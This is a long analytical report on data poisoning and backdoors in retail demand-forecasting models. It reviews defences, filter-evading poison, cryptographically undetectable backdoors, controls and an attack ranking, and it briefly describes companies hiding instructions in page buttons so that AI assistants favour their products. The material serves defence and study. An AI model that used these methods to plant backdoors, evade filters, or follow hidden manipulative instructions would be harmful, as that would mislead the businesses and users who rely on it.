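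On PEMS03, TimeGuard increased the distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 2.5%. The distance was about 36 for models without a backdoor in Lin and colleagues' original BackTime experiment, so TimeGuard had probably removed most of the backdoor's effect. However, forecasts score well on this measure if they are far from the target, even if they are also far from the true values.

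When the researchers made TimeGuard judge whole windows instead of separate channels, the distance fell to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. The distance fell to 22.9 when they used training error alone to enlarge the pool. Removing both tests for the starting pool made little difference against BackTime, leaving the distance at 38.6. Judging channels separately and avoiding similar windows later in training therefore seem to provide most of TimeGuard's protection.

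TimeGuard did less well on the transformer data. Against BackTime, its distance of 1.44 was barely better than PDB's 1.42, and its error on clean inputs was 14% higher than with no defence. The researchers also designed an attack to evade TimeGuard by making the poisoned windows less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards. On PEMS03, this attack reduced TimeGuard's distance from 39.3 to 30.6, which was still twice the distance without a defence. Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual.

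Retail data could cause other problems for TimeGuard. A product with three years of sales has little history to spare, and TimeGuard leaves at least half of it out of training. Promotions with the same discount may produce similar windows, which the method might reject as suspicious, much as TRIM discarded the true cold weeks. TimeGuard also targets backdoors, and its tests provide no evidence that it would stop an attack that falsifies records to show a slow decline in sales.

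### Poison designed to pass a filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that attackers who plan for a data filter can get poisoned examples past it. They attacked linear classifiers by adding false examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam detector, and from 12% to 29% for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

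The false examples got past five kinds of filter. Two removed examples too far from the centre of their category, each measuring distance differently. The others removed examples with a large training error, unusual combinations of values, or no close neighbours. The researchers also tried earlier attacks that were not designed to evade filters, and these failed.

Placing false examples close together defeats the neighbour filter. In the soup table, one week with five displays and no sales would stand out. But if there were six identical weeks like this, each would match the other five exactly, so a filter that checks the five nearest rows would flag none of them. To get past filters that depend less on a few rows, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging false examples that stayed within the filter's limits.

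To get past a filter that removes training examples with large errors, attackers could start with the bad model they wanted the victim to learn and look for false examples that fitted it well. Once the victim had learned that model, the false examples no longer had large errors.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which few outsiders would. Koh and colleagues also considered only automatic filters, so some of the false examples might have looked strange to a person. Clustering helps false examples pass a neighbour filter, which removes rows that are too isolated, but it can expose them to TimeGuard, which avoids windows that are too similar. Combining the two approaches would limit an attacker's options, but would probably remove more honest data as well.

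### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest firm can train a classifier with a backdoor that no practical test will find. One of their methods adds a hidden check to any model. The check tests whether tiny changes to the input contain a valid digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

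A customer who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a digital signature to find a single input where the two versions of the model differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge these signatures efficiently, an assumption that online banking also relies on. It doesn't cover a customer who can read the model's code and might notice the hidden check. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the researchers showed that this kind can survive it.

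A sales history would have little room to hide a signature. One common type is 512 bits long, so an attacker who stored one bit in each sales figure, by making it odd or even, would need nearly ten years of weekly figures or 17 months of daily ones. A weather feed with many stations and several decimal places would have much more room.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other method hides a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The dishonest firm uses the normal training algorithm on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, including a network with one hidden layer, and assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

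Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They also report that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret key could produce stronger effects than the backdoor did, a weakness Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Their own backdoored model is statistically so close to one without a backdoor that even unlimited computing power would give a tester little advantage in telling them apart. Their method requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compress the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

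This backdoor also has a different effect: it lets the attacker make a large change to the input while the output hardly changes. In forecasting, it could perhaps hide a real surge in demand, but it wouldn't let the attacker choose any forecast they liked.

All these proofs concern an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko considered attackers who influence training only through the labels on the examples. If those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples can train a model to recognise it too. Such an attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

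Kaneko's result concerns identifying a backdoor's trigger, so the company must still notice the attack itself. The defender also needs examples with and without the trigger. A retailer might collect these after an incident but is unlikely to have them beforehand. Kaneko's experiments used language models, so nobody yet knows how many examples a forecasting backdoor would require.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

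A company can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The paper's methods need only the model's answers, not its parameters.

The idea is easiest to see with the linear soup model:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × last week's sales + 0.3 × sales the week before

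Suppose sales of 131 tins last week and 117 the week before are a trigger. Without the backdoor, the model would forecast 120.6 tins, but with it the model forecasts 360. The supermarket can instead request forecasts for two other inputs whose sales figures average 131 and 117. The model forecasts 107.6 for sales of 81 and 157, and 133.6 for sales of 181 and 77. These forecasts average 120.6, the same as the forecast without the backdoor. The supermarket can repeat this with many random pairs of inputs and take the median, in case one of the pairs contains a trigger.

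The inputs need to be spread across the normal range of sales. Another defence adds a little random noise to the input and averages the resulting forecasts, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting every forecast near the trigger. Corrupting forecasts across the whole normal range would make the model visibly inaccurate.

Averaging gives the right answer here because the true relationship is a straight line. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of the method work for relationships close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no problems that includes shallow decision trees. Demand for soup may be roughly linear over a small range, but promotions, holidays and empty shelves can disrupt that relationship. If demand is close to linear, a supermarket with enough trustworthy sales records could train its own linear model instead of using the suspicious one.

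## Controls on data sources, model files and orders

A company that can't reliably detect poisoned records can still make false data harder to submit, reduce its effect on forecasts and stop a bad forecast from becoming a large purchase. Most of these controls come from accounting and ordinary computer security. Few researchers have measured how well they work in forecasting, so the evidence for them is largely arithmetic and incidents in other fields.

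### Comparing independent feeds

Suppose three weather stations near a supermarket read 16.5, 16.9 and 17.2 degrees, and an attacker heats the second thermometer until it reads 21.9. The average rises from 16.9 to 18.5, but the median rises only from 16.9 to 17.2 and stays there however hot the thermometer gets. To push the median above 17.2, the attacker would have to falsify a second reading.

If the supermarket used the median of three weather services' forecasts, an attacker who controlled one service could only move the result between the other two forecasts. This works even if the supermarket doesn't notice the attack, so it helps against small changes. In the experiment on Swiss electricity demand, the attacker changed temperatures by at most 2.2°C. Forecasts that nobody has tampered with can differ by that much, so an alarm for disagreement would often go off when there was no attack.

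This protection disappears if the feeds share a source. Three weather companies may all use the same airport station, and fake accidents on Waze also appeared on Google Maps. A buyer who pays for extra subscriptions therefore also has to ask where each supplier gets its data.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends a similar check for data collected from the web, which is to trust an item only if many websites agree on it. A retailer could accept a festival date only if the venue, the town council and a ticket seller all list it, but it would then miss some small local events.

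A supermarket can check its sales figures against its stock, even though no outside supplier can sell it a second set for comparison. If a shop starts the week with 40 tins of soup, receives 200 and counts 60 at the end, 180 tins have left the shelf. If the tills recorded only 120 sales, either 60 tins went missing or someone changed the record. Stock records in British supermarkets are typically wrong by three or four units, so a gap of 60 is worth investigating, unlike a gap of five. The main cost is paying staff to count the stock.

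### Limiting what one source can change

A company can calculate each forecast with and without an outside feed and limit the difference. Suppose a weather feed raises a supermarket's soup forecast from 100 tins to 160, but the supermarket allows a change of at most 20%, so the forecast becomes 120. If the weather data is false, the forecast is 20 tins too high instead of 60. If the cold weather is real, the forecast is 40 tins too low. The limit suits feeds that rarely change a forecast much. It suits weather data less well, because companies usually buy it for the few weeks when it has a large effect.

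NIST describes defences that split the training records into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the results. Researchers designed them for classifiers, whose outputs can be combined by vote, but forecasts can be combined by taking the median. A manufacturer with records from 50 retailers could train five models on ten retailers each. Suppose four of the models forecast 98, 99, 101 and 103 tins. If a dishonest retailer has poisoned the fifth, that model's forecast could be anything, but the median stays between 99 and 101. The manufacturer has to split the records by retailer, because a random split would spread the false rows across all five models.

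However, each model learns from only a fifth of the data, and taking the median may discard the contribution of the only retailer with records from a cold region. Joint training may also lose that contribution if the coordinator takes the median of partners' updates instead of clipping them.

Limits on each account don't work if anyone can open more accounts. Uber alleged that its rival Ola used more than 93,000 accounts. A limit for each verified business or payment card is harder to get around, but the checks take up honest customers' time.

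A supplier can sometimes remove the reason to pad orders. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, who analysed the rationing game, suggested dividing scarce goods according to past sales instead of current orders. If both chip customers bought the same amount last year, each gets 500 of the 1,000 chips, whatever it orders now. However, this is unfair to a customer whose business is growing.

### Waiting before training on new data

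A company can hold new records for a few weeks before training on them. In that time, customers cancel duplicate orders, marketplaces remove fake purchases and weather enthusiasts report strange temperatures. The delay helps only if someone uses it to correct the records. The NSA advises publishers of web datasets to freeze edits long enough for someone to review them, since an attacker then has to keep control of the page for longer.

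Documented attacks on working models suggest that learning from new data immediately is a weakness. In three examples listed by NIST, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. All three relied on the victim continually updating its model with new data, as did the simulated attack on a supermarket's weekend order. The simulated attack falsified only the last three weeks of sales before the decision, so waiting four weeks before training on new sales data would have kept every false record out of the model.

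But delaying the training data also makes the model slower to adapt to real changes in demand. If demand is growing by 2% a week, a four-week-old sales level is about 8% too low. Picnic replaced its boosted trees partly because they failed to adapt to the pandemic, and a delay would have made this worse. The delay also protects only the model's parameters. Tampered sales data can still distort the next forecast, because the model uses last week's sales as an input.

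### Signed and versioned records

To sign a record digitally, the sender's software calculates a hash of the record and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record. If an attacker changes 160 tins to 100 in the record before it arrives, the check fails.

The NSA asks companies to sign original data and to have whoever changes it later sign the change. The changes go into a log that people can add to but not overwrite. If a planner changes a cold week's sales from 160 to 100, the log keeps both figures, with the planner's signature on the second. The company should check the log before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails. A million corrections of 100 bytes each take up only about 100 megabytes. Managing the signing keys takes more work than storing the log, because staff leave, keys get lost and every data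 supplier has to agree to sign.

A signature proves whose key was used to sign a value, but not that the value is true. If the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport had signed its readings, the reading of 21.9 degrees would have carried a valid signature. Signed AIS messages would stop an outsider from inventing a ship, but a real ship with a spoofed GPS receiver would sign a false position. A thief who gets into a retailer's account may also be able to sign with the retailer's key.

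Blockchain records have the same limit. A blockchain is a log that many organisations keep copies of. Each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the later hashes, and the other copies still show the original. This protects an entry only after someone has made it. If a customer who needs 800 chips enters an order for 1,600, every copy of the blockchain will show 1,600.

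A shared blockchain is most useful when the companies sharing a log don't trust any one member to keep it. Otherwise, an ordinary signed log offers much the same protection with less coordination. Getting companies to coordinate can be the hardest part. In 2022 the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, their blockchain platform for shipping documents, because they hadn't achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed.

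### Model files and their components

Companies that use boosted trees can easily avoid hidden code in model files. LightGBM and XGBoost can both save a model in their own formats, which store its splits and values but no executable code. The safetensors format does the same for a neural network's parameters. Many teams still use pickle to save the steps around the model, such as the code that turns dates into columns, so the risk often remains there. None of these formats stops an attacker from changing the promotion parameter from 0.30 to 0.20, because both are valid numbers.

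Signing the model file does stop that change if the forecasting server refuses files without a valid signature. The signing key has to be on a system that people with access to the model storage can't use, because otherwise whoever edits the parameter can also sign the altered file. Signing doesn't help if a malicious library changed the parameters before the company signed them. NIST calls protection against this kind of tampering a critical open problem.

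*AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a case of model tampering that signatures could have caught. In 2023 researchers altered a popular open-source model to spread specific misinformation and uploaded it to a public site, where it looked legitimate and passed normal tests. The altered copy couldn't have carried the original publisher's signature, but this would have protected users only if the publisher signed its models and users checked the signatures.

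The article also recommends keeping a list of components, often called a software bill of materials, that records the version and source of every library, dataset and pretrained model. The list does not prevent attacks by itself, but when the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning announced that two versions contained malicious code, a company with a current list could have found out within minutes whether it used either one. Software can list the libraries automatically, but staff usually have to record the datasets by hand.

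The list of software packages should include each file's hash as well as its name. In 2022 attackers compromised test versions of PyTorch through dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of one that a project already uses, and the installer fetches the malicious one. The substituted package has the expected name, but its hash would not match the one on the list.

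The evidence that these measures prevent losses is thin. Infosecurity Magazine cites an IBM report in which 13% of organisations had suffered AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the percentage of organisations with no breach that also lacked these controls, it's impossible to tell how much difference the controls made.

If a company distrusts a model file, it can rebuild the model from saved copies of the data, code and libraries, as long as the copies are older than the attack. The Snowflake thieves used some passwords that had been stolen years earlier, so a company that keeps only last month's copy may have saved the poisoned data. Keeping a few copies from each of the past several years takes some storage but gives the company more dates to go back to.

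### Comparing the model with a simple forecast

A simple forecast, such as last year's sales for the same week adjusted for recent growth, can reveal a large error in a more complicated model. When the backdoored soup model forecast 360 tins instead of 121, almost any simple method would have given a very different number. The check takes little extra work, since many companies already calculate a simple forecast to judge whether their main model is worth using.

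The simple forecast must not depend on the same false data as the model. A four-week average would fall with a false decline in recent sales, just as the model's forecast does. Last year's sales are a safer basis if the company has kept a signed copy of them.

Simple forecasts can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the system. At Field Nation, this kind of method did well for the whole market but badly for individual customers. This suggests comparing totals for a shop or product category, where a disagreement is stronger evidence of tampering. But an attacker who changes only the soup forecast in one shop will barely affect the total. Smaller changes, such as the edited promotion parameter, are even harder to catch because they fall well within the normal error of a simple method.

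### Caps on orders

An order cap works whether the attacker changed the data, the model or the inputs, but it also blocks correct orders. In the earlier example of fresh soup, the best order is normally 109 pots. If the supermarket limits orders to within 15% of that, it always orders between 93 and 125 pots. The table gives the expected cost of over- and under-ordering in two situations.

| Situation | Cost without the cap | Cost with the cap |
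| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker makes the forecast 30% too low | 94 | 58 |
| Average demand really rises from 100 to 150, and the forecast is right | 44 | 106 |

The cap saves 36 in an attack and costs 62 when demand really surges. The supermarket therefore loses money by enforcing the cap automatically, unless attacks are more common than surges of this size, which is unlikely. It makes more sense to let the order through once somebody has confirmed the reason for the change.

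The cap also needs a stable reference point. If the supermarket limits each order to within 15% of the previous one, an attacker can reduce orders from 109 pots to 93 and then to 79. Comparing orders with the same season last year prevents this but makes the cap less suitable for new products.

A cap on the total order from one supplier can catch changes too small to notice on any single product. Suppose a supplier sells the supermarket 400 products in similar quantities, and each order normally varies by about 20%. If the variations are independent, the total varies by only about 1%, so if an attacker raised every order by 8%, the total would stand out. Real totals vary more because holidays and heatwaves affect many products at once. The check is still worthwhile because it is easy to run and it limits the total, which is what a dishonest supplier gains from.

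### When planners overrule the forecast

Someone has to review the orders that exceed a cap. If Ocado flagged one in 10,000 of its 70 million daily forecasts and each took two minutes to check, the work would occupy about 29 people full-time. Most companies would have to limit review to the orders with the most money at stake.

Reviewers can also make forecasts worse. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction, apparently because planners were too optimistic about sales.

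Because of that bias, a planner who expects strong sales might correct a forecast that an attacker has lowered but accept one that a supplier has inflated.

In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that letting staff override a stocking tool reduced profitability by about 6% on average, although it helped with products whose sales were still growing. The usual explanation for such results is that overrides help when people have information that the model wasn't given, but do harm when people react to noise in the data it already uses.

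A reviewer is unlikely to help by looking only at a falsified sales history, but might help by phoning the shop to ask whether the shelf was empty. A company could ask reviewers to confirm a specific fact, such as a promotion or a cold spell, and use the simple forecast if they can't. It should also log who made each override and later compare the override with actual sales, because an attacker with a planner's password could enter a false order without poisoning anything.

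### Recovering after an incident

After an attack, a company has to keep buying stock while it investigates. It can use the simple forecast to order the affected products, stop retraining the model and cancel false orders that suppliers haven't yet shipped. It should also tell its suppliers which orders were false. A wholesaler that learns in time that an order for 116 tins was a mistake can leave it out of its average and order 116 itself instead of 124.

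The company must then find out when the false data began. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces a wrong prediction back to the training records responsible. With a versioned log, the company can restore the data from before the false records began and add back later records from sources it still trusts. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data, but investigators need to see it, so it's better to keep a copy that no training program can access.

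The company also has to correct its sales records for demand it couldn't meet during the attack, or the rebuilt model will underestimate demand for products that were out of stock.

Infosecurity Magazine recommends practising recovery, including returning to an earlier model and rebuilding from clean data. Nobody appears to have published a test of how long recovery takes in a forecasting system. Morrisons' backup system did not prevent every shortage after the attack on Blue Yonder.

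### What official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They ask organisations to sign, log and encrypt data, restrict access, and filter out anomalies before every training run. They also suggest requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, though a supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked.

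Some of their advice fits forecasting poorly. They say gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. That may be true on average, but a company that relied on it would miss a gradual false decline like the one that got past the supermarket's monitor. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few poisoned examples. This dilutes false rows in a linear regression, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with a language model, adding clean examples created the backdoor.

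NIST is more cautious about what defences can achieve. It says monitoring accuracy will usually reveal attacks that make a model worse in general, but targeted attacks are notoriously hard to stop. It cites a mathematical proof that no defence can rule out every attack on a subgroup of the data. For a retailer, that subgroup could be one shop's data from cold weeks. NIST therefore recommends access controls, data validation and records of where data came from. It also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, but warns that it can reduce the model's accuracy.

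### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and falsified inputs. An ordinary demand-forecasting system isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 15 doesn't cover it.

The infrastructure category of the Act's high-risk list covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in shops or warehouses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude even forecasts of energy demand for running an electricity grid, because other systems handle safety. They also exclude a system that analyses traffic without directly controlling it, but include one that adjusts traffic lights.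 A delivery company's route planner is much closer to the excluded traffic system. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, made the exclusion clearer. A system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, without a safety role, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that forecasts a hospital's blood supplies might fall under this exception, but the supply of medical goods isn't on the infrastructure list either.

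Some logistics software could still be high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that allocate work according to people's individual behaviour or personal traits. This could cover a program that assigns delivery routes based on each driver's past performance. Article 15 applies to systems on this list from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

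The NIS2 directive, a general EU cybersecurity law, may matter more to these companies. It covers many larger food wholesalers, food manufacturers and courier companies. It requires them to manage risks to the computer systems they depend on, including risks from their suppliers, but has no specific rules for forecasting models.

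## Which attacks matter most for commercial data pipelines

Few companies can afford every control, so they must choose which attacks to prepare for. People already send companies inflated orders, fake web traffic and false ship positions because they gain from it. Researchers have written far more about backdoors and false data rows calculated to distort a model, but nobody has reported a real case of either in forecasting.

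### Ranking the attacks

The table compares nine attacks by the access and knowledge they require, who gains, how long the effect lasts, how likely the company is to notice, and whether anyone has carried them out. The ranking gives most weight to whether people already use the attack and profit from it, then to how easily they can get access. Where two attacks are otherwise close, duration and the chance of being noticed decide the order. D marks claims documented in real cases, E marks claims shown in experiments, and I marks claims that can only be inferred from arithmetic or from how the systems work.

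| Attack | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Who gains, and how much | How long it lasts | Chance of being noticed | Has it happened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inflated partner forecasts | An ordinary customer's (D) | How the supplier divides scarce stock (D) | The customer: a third more stock in the chip example (I) | Until someone subtracts cancelled orders (I) | Low in a shortage, high afterwards (D) | Yes, repeatedly (D) |
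| 2. Fake orders and traffic | A browser or buyer accounts (D) | Almost none (D) | Sellers, through a higher search rank; amount unknown (D) | Until someone removes the false records (I) | Low: marketplaces penalised 2.2% of sellers (D) | Yes, mostly to mislead search rankings (D) |
| 3. Falsified outside feeds | A sensor, transmitter or set of phones (D) | The feed, not the model (D) | Ship owners evading sanctions; amount unknown (D) | A few forecasts, or longer if the data enters training (I) | High for jumps (D), low for slow drifts (I) | Yes, but not to change an order (D) |
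| 4. Records rewritten through a compromised account | A stolen password or an insider's login (D) | Which records the model uses (I) | A supplier or competitor; amount unknown (I) | Until someone restores the records (I) | Low if the change is gradual (E) | Stolen accounts yes, rewritten sales histories not known (D) |
| 5. Replaced model files or libraries | A publisher's account or a convincing fake (D) | Little, to steal passwords (D) | Thieves; amount unknown (D) | Until the company replaces the software and its keys (D) | Mixed: scanners miss some files (D) | Yes, for theft (D) |
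| 6. Edited parameters | Write access to the stored model (I) | Which parameter to change (I) | A competitor: promotion forecasts 9.5% lower in the soup example (I) | Usually until retraining (I) | High with a file hash, low without (I) | Not known in forecasting (I) |
| 7. Poisoned updates in joint training | A place among the partners (E) | The shared model (E) | A partner that competes with the others; amount unknown (I) | Until honest updates reverse it (I) | Low if the updates are encrypted (I) | Only in experiments (E) |
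| 8. Mathematically optimised poisoning | Part of the training data (E) | Similar data, ideally the model too (E) | A supplier or competitor; amount unknown (I) | Until the false rows leave the training data (I) | Low with common filters (E) | Only in experiments (E) |
| 9. Backdoors in supplied datasets | Training data and later inputs (E) | Similar data (E) | Whoever knows the trigger: 8 extra pots per order in the soup example (I) | Until enough retraining on clean data (E) | Very low (E) | Only in experiments (E) |

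The gains explain much of this ranking. In the chip example, a customer that doubles its order gets 167 more chips and only has to type a larger number. A soup supplier that plants a backdoor in a supermarket's sales history gets much less for its effort. Within the limits of the BackTime attack, the trigger adds at most 8 pots to an order. If the supplier earns 2 on each pot, it gains 16 per shop, or 8,000 if it can set off the trigger in 500 shops at once. Anyone with the access this requires could probably find an easier way to get a false order through.

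A company more concerned about its worst possible loss than about the most likely attack should instead rank compromised accounts and malicious libraries first, because either could give an attacker access to the sales history, the model and the ordering system at once.

### What practitioners fear

Organisations feared poisoning before most of the evidence about it existed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) asked 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning. Model stealing, in which someone copies a model by querying it, came second with six. None chose attacks on software dependencies or on the supply of models, although 26 of the 28 built their systems with ready-made toolkits or rented services.

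Few of these answers came from experience. Only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and the researchers suspected people were remembering Microsoft's Tay chatbot. One security analyst was more worried about fake emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

In PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights*, 52% of security and risk leaders put data poisoning among the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. The same share named falsified inputs, and 53% named AI-run networks of hijacked computers. The survey ran from May to July 2026 and drew answers from 3,934 executives across 71 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026). These figures measure how prepared leaders feel, not how often the attacks occur.

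One survey suggests that data poisoning is already common, but its figures are hard to believe. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security staff in Britain and the United States said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year, while only 19% reported ransomware. A company can easily miss poisoned data, but it will usually notice ransomware because the attackers demand money. IO, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey.

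Far fewer people report an attack on machine learning when asked to describe what happened. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 said someone had got around their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described something that counted as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted it was deliberate. Others described data breaches, or intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

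Two of the 139 described poisoning. One gave almost no details. The other said that a partner's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This attack needed no technical skill, and the attackers were people the company had asked for data.

### Whether real attackers use mathematics

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the attacks researchers publish. The optimised attacks on regression calculate gradients to decide how to change each false row.

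In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no case involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They also looked at about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

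Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars.

Papers on poisoning also tend to assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared 16 such papers in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that 13 assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while the other three assumed more. They then surveyed 271 practitioners, 71.6% of whom said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's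 inputs, and a backdoor attack requires both.

But the survey also gives reasons to take poisoning seriously. Almost half the practitioners (48.1%) adapted models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could reach their systems through the original model without touching their data. Some also trained mainly on public data. And Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders, so a manufacturer could truthfully answer that outsiders can't reach its training data even if its customers were adding inflated orders to it.

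An attacker can also poison a model without computing any gradients, as the Flip attack on regression models does. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) similarly say in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that backdooring an image classifier with a fixed trigger requires almost no knowledge of the model, so it suits attackers with little time or computing power. The evidence from Apruzzese's group mostly concerns phishing pages shown to a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't count against crude poisoning.

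It may also be impossible to tell afterwards how an attacker chose the false data. An investigator who finds ten false weeks in a sales table can't see any calculation behind the numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients for this purpose.

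The cost argument may weaken as AI improves. Help Net Security reports PwC's assessment that the most advanced models can find and exploit unknown software flaws with minimal human involvement. Such a model could presumably also write the program for an optimised poisoning attack. The attacker would still need access to the data, which is the harder part of most attacks in the table.

### What the incident records contain

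Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but their totals are a poor guide to attacks on models. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,460 for the same database, and 9,218 for the OECD's incident monitor. The OECD's monitor can count one incident several times if news articles about it appear far apart in time. Both databases also include accidents and harmful uses of AI, and both miss many harms.

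Collections of attacks are much smaller. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 documented scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Its keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 results, but a search for words like "attack" presumably also returns incidents where people used AI to attack others. Even ATLAS may overstate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, and argued that some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted and others were academics' tests with no malicious intent.

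In the largest comparison of experts' opinions with incidents, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) classified 6,639 incidents involving language models and compared them with a ranking by about 29 security practitioners. The incidents and the ranking agreed only weakly. Lambros and Wilson couldn't measure poisoning because they couldn't estimate how many real cases their method had missed, so its place in the combined ranking came entirely from the practitioners' votes. About 95% of the incidents came from databases of software flaws, where a false sales record would be unlikely to appear.

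Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe simple methods. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) summarises research on 602 companies. In about one in five of the companies with an AI-related incident, the attacker got in through a compromised interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 32% of 302 security leaders reported attacks made through the prompts given to an AI application. In HiddenLayer's (2026) survey of 250 security and IT leaders, the most common source of AI-related breaches was malware in public collections of models and code, at 35%. HiddenLayer sells protection against such malware, but its finding still contrasts sharply with 2020, when none of Kumar's 28 organisations chose this kind of attack.

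Ordinary companies also manipulate AI systems for commercial gain. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft examined 60 days of web links in emails and found 50 attempts, by 31 companies, to make AI assistants favour their products. The companies, which were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and food, hid instructions in buttons that offered to summarise a page. They only had to write a sentence telling the assistant what to remember.

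These reports support what Apruzzese's group says about how people attack. They also suggest that practitioners were right to worry about false data but underestimated the threat from malicious software. We can't tell from them how common poisoning is in forecasting, because almost all of them concern language models or general computer security.

### How the ranking changes with the company

Fake orders and traffic matter most for a retailer that retrains its forecasting model every day on web traffic. Suppose a product normally gets 5,000 page views and 100 orders a day, so the model predicts one order for every 50 views. Bots then double the views. The forecast rises to 200 orders, but only 100 people buy. After enough days of retraining, the model predicts one order for every 100 views, and when the bots leave, the forecast falls to 50. The retailer first buys too much stock and then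 too little. This can happen even if the bots' owner only wanted to copy prices.

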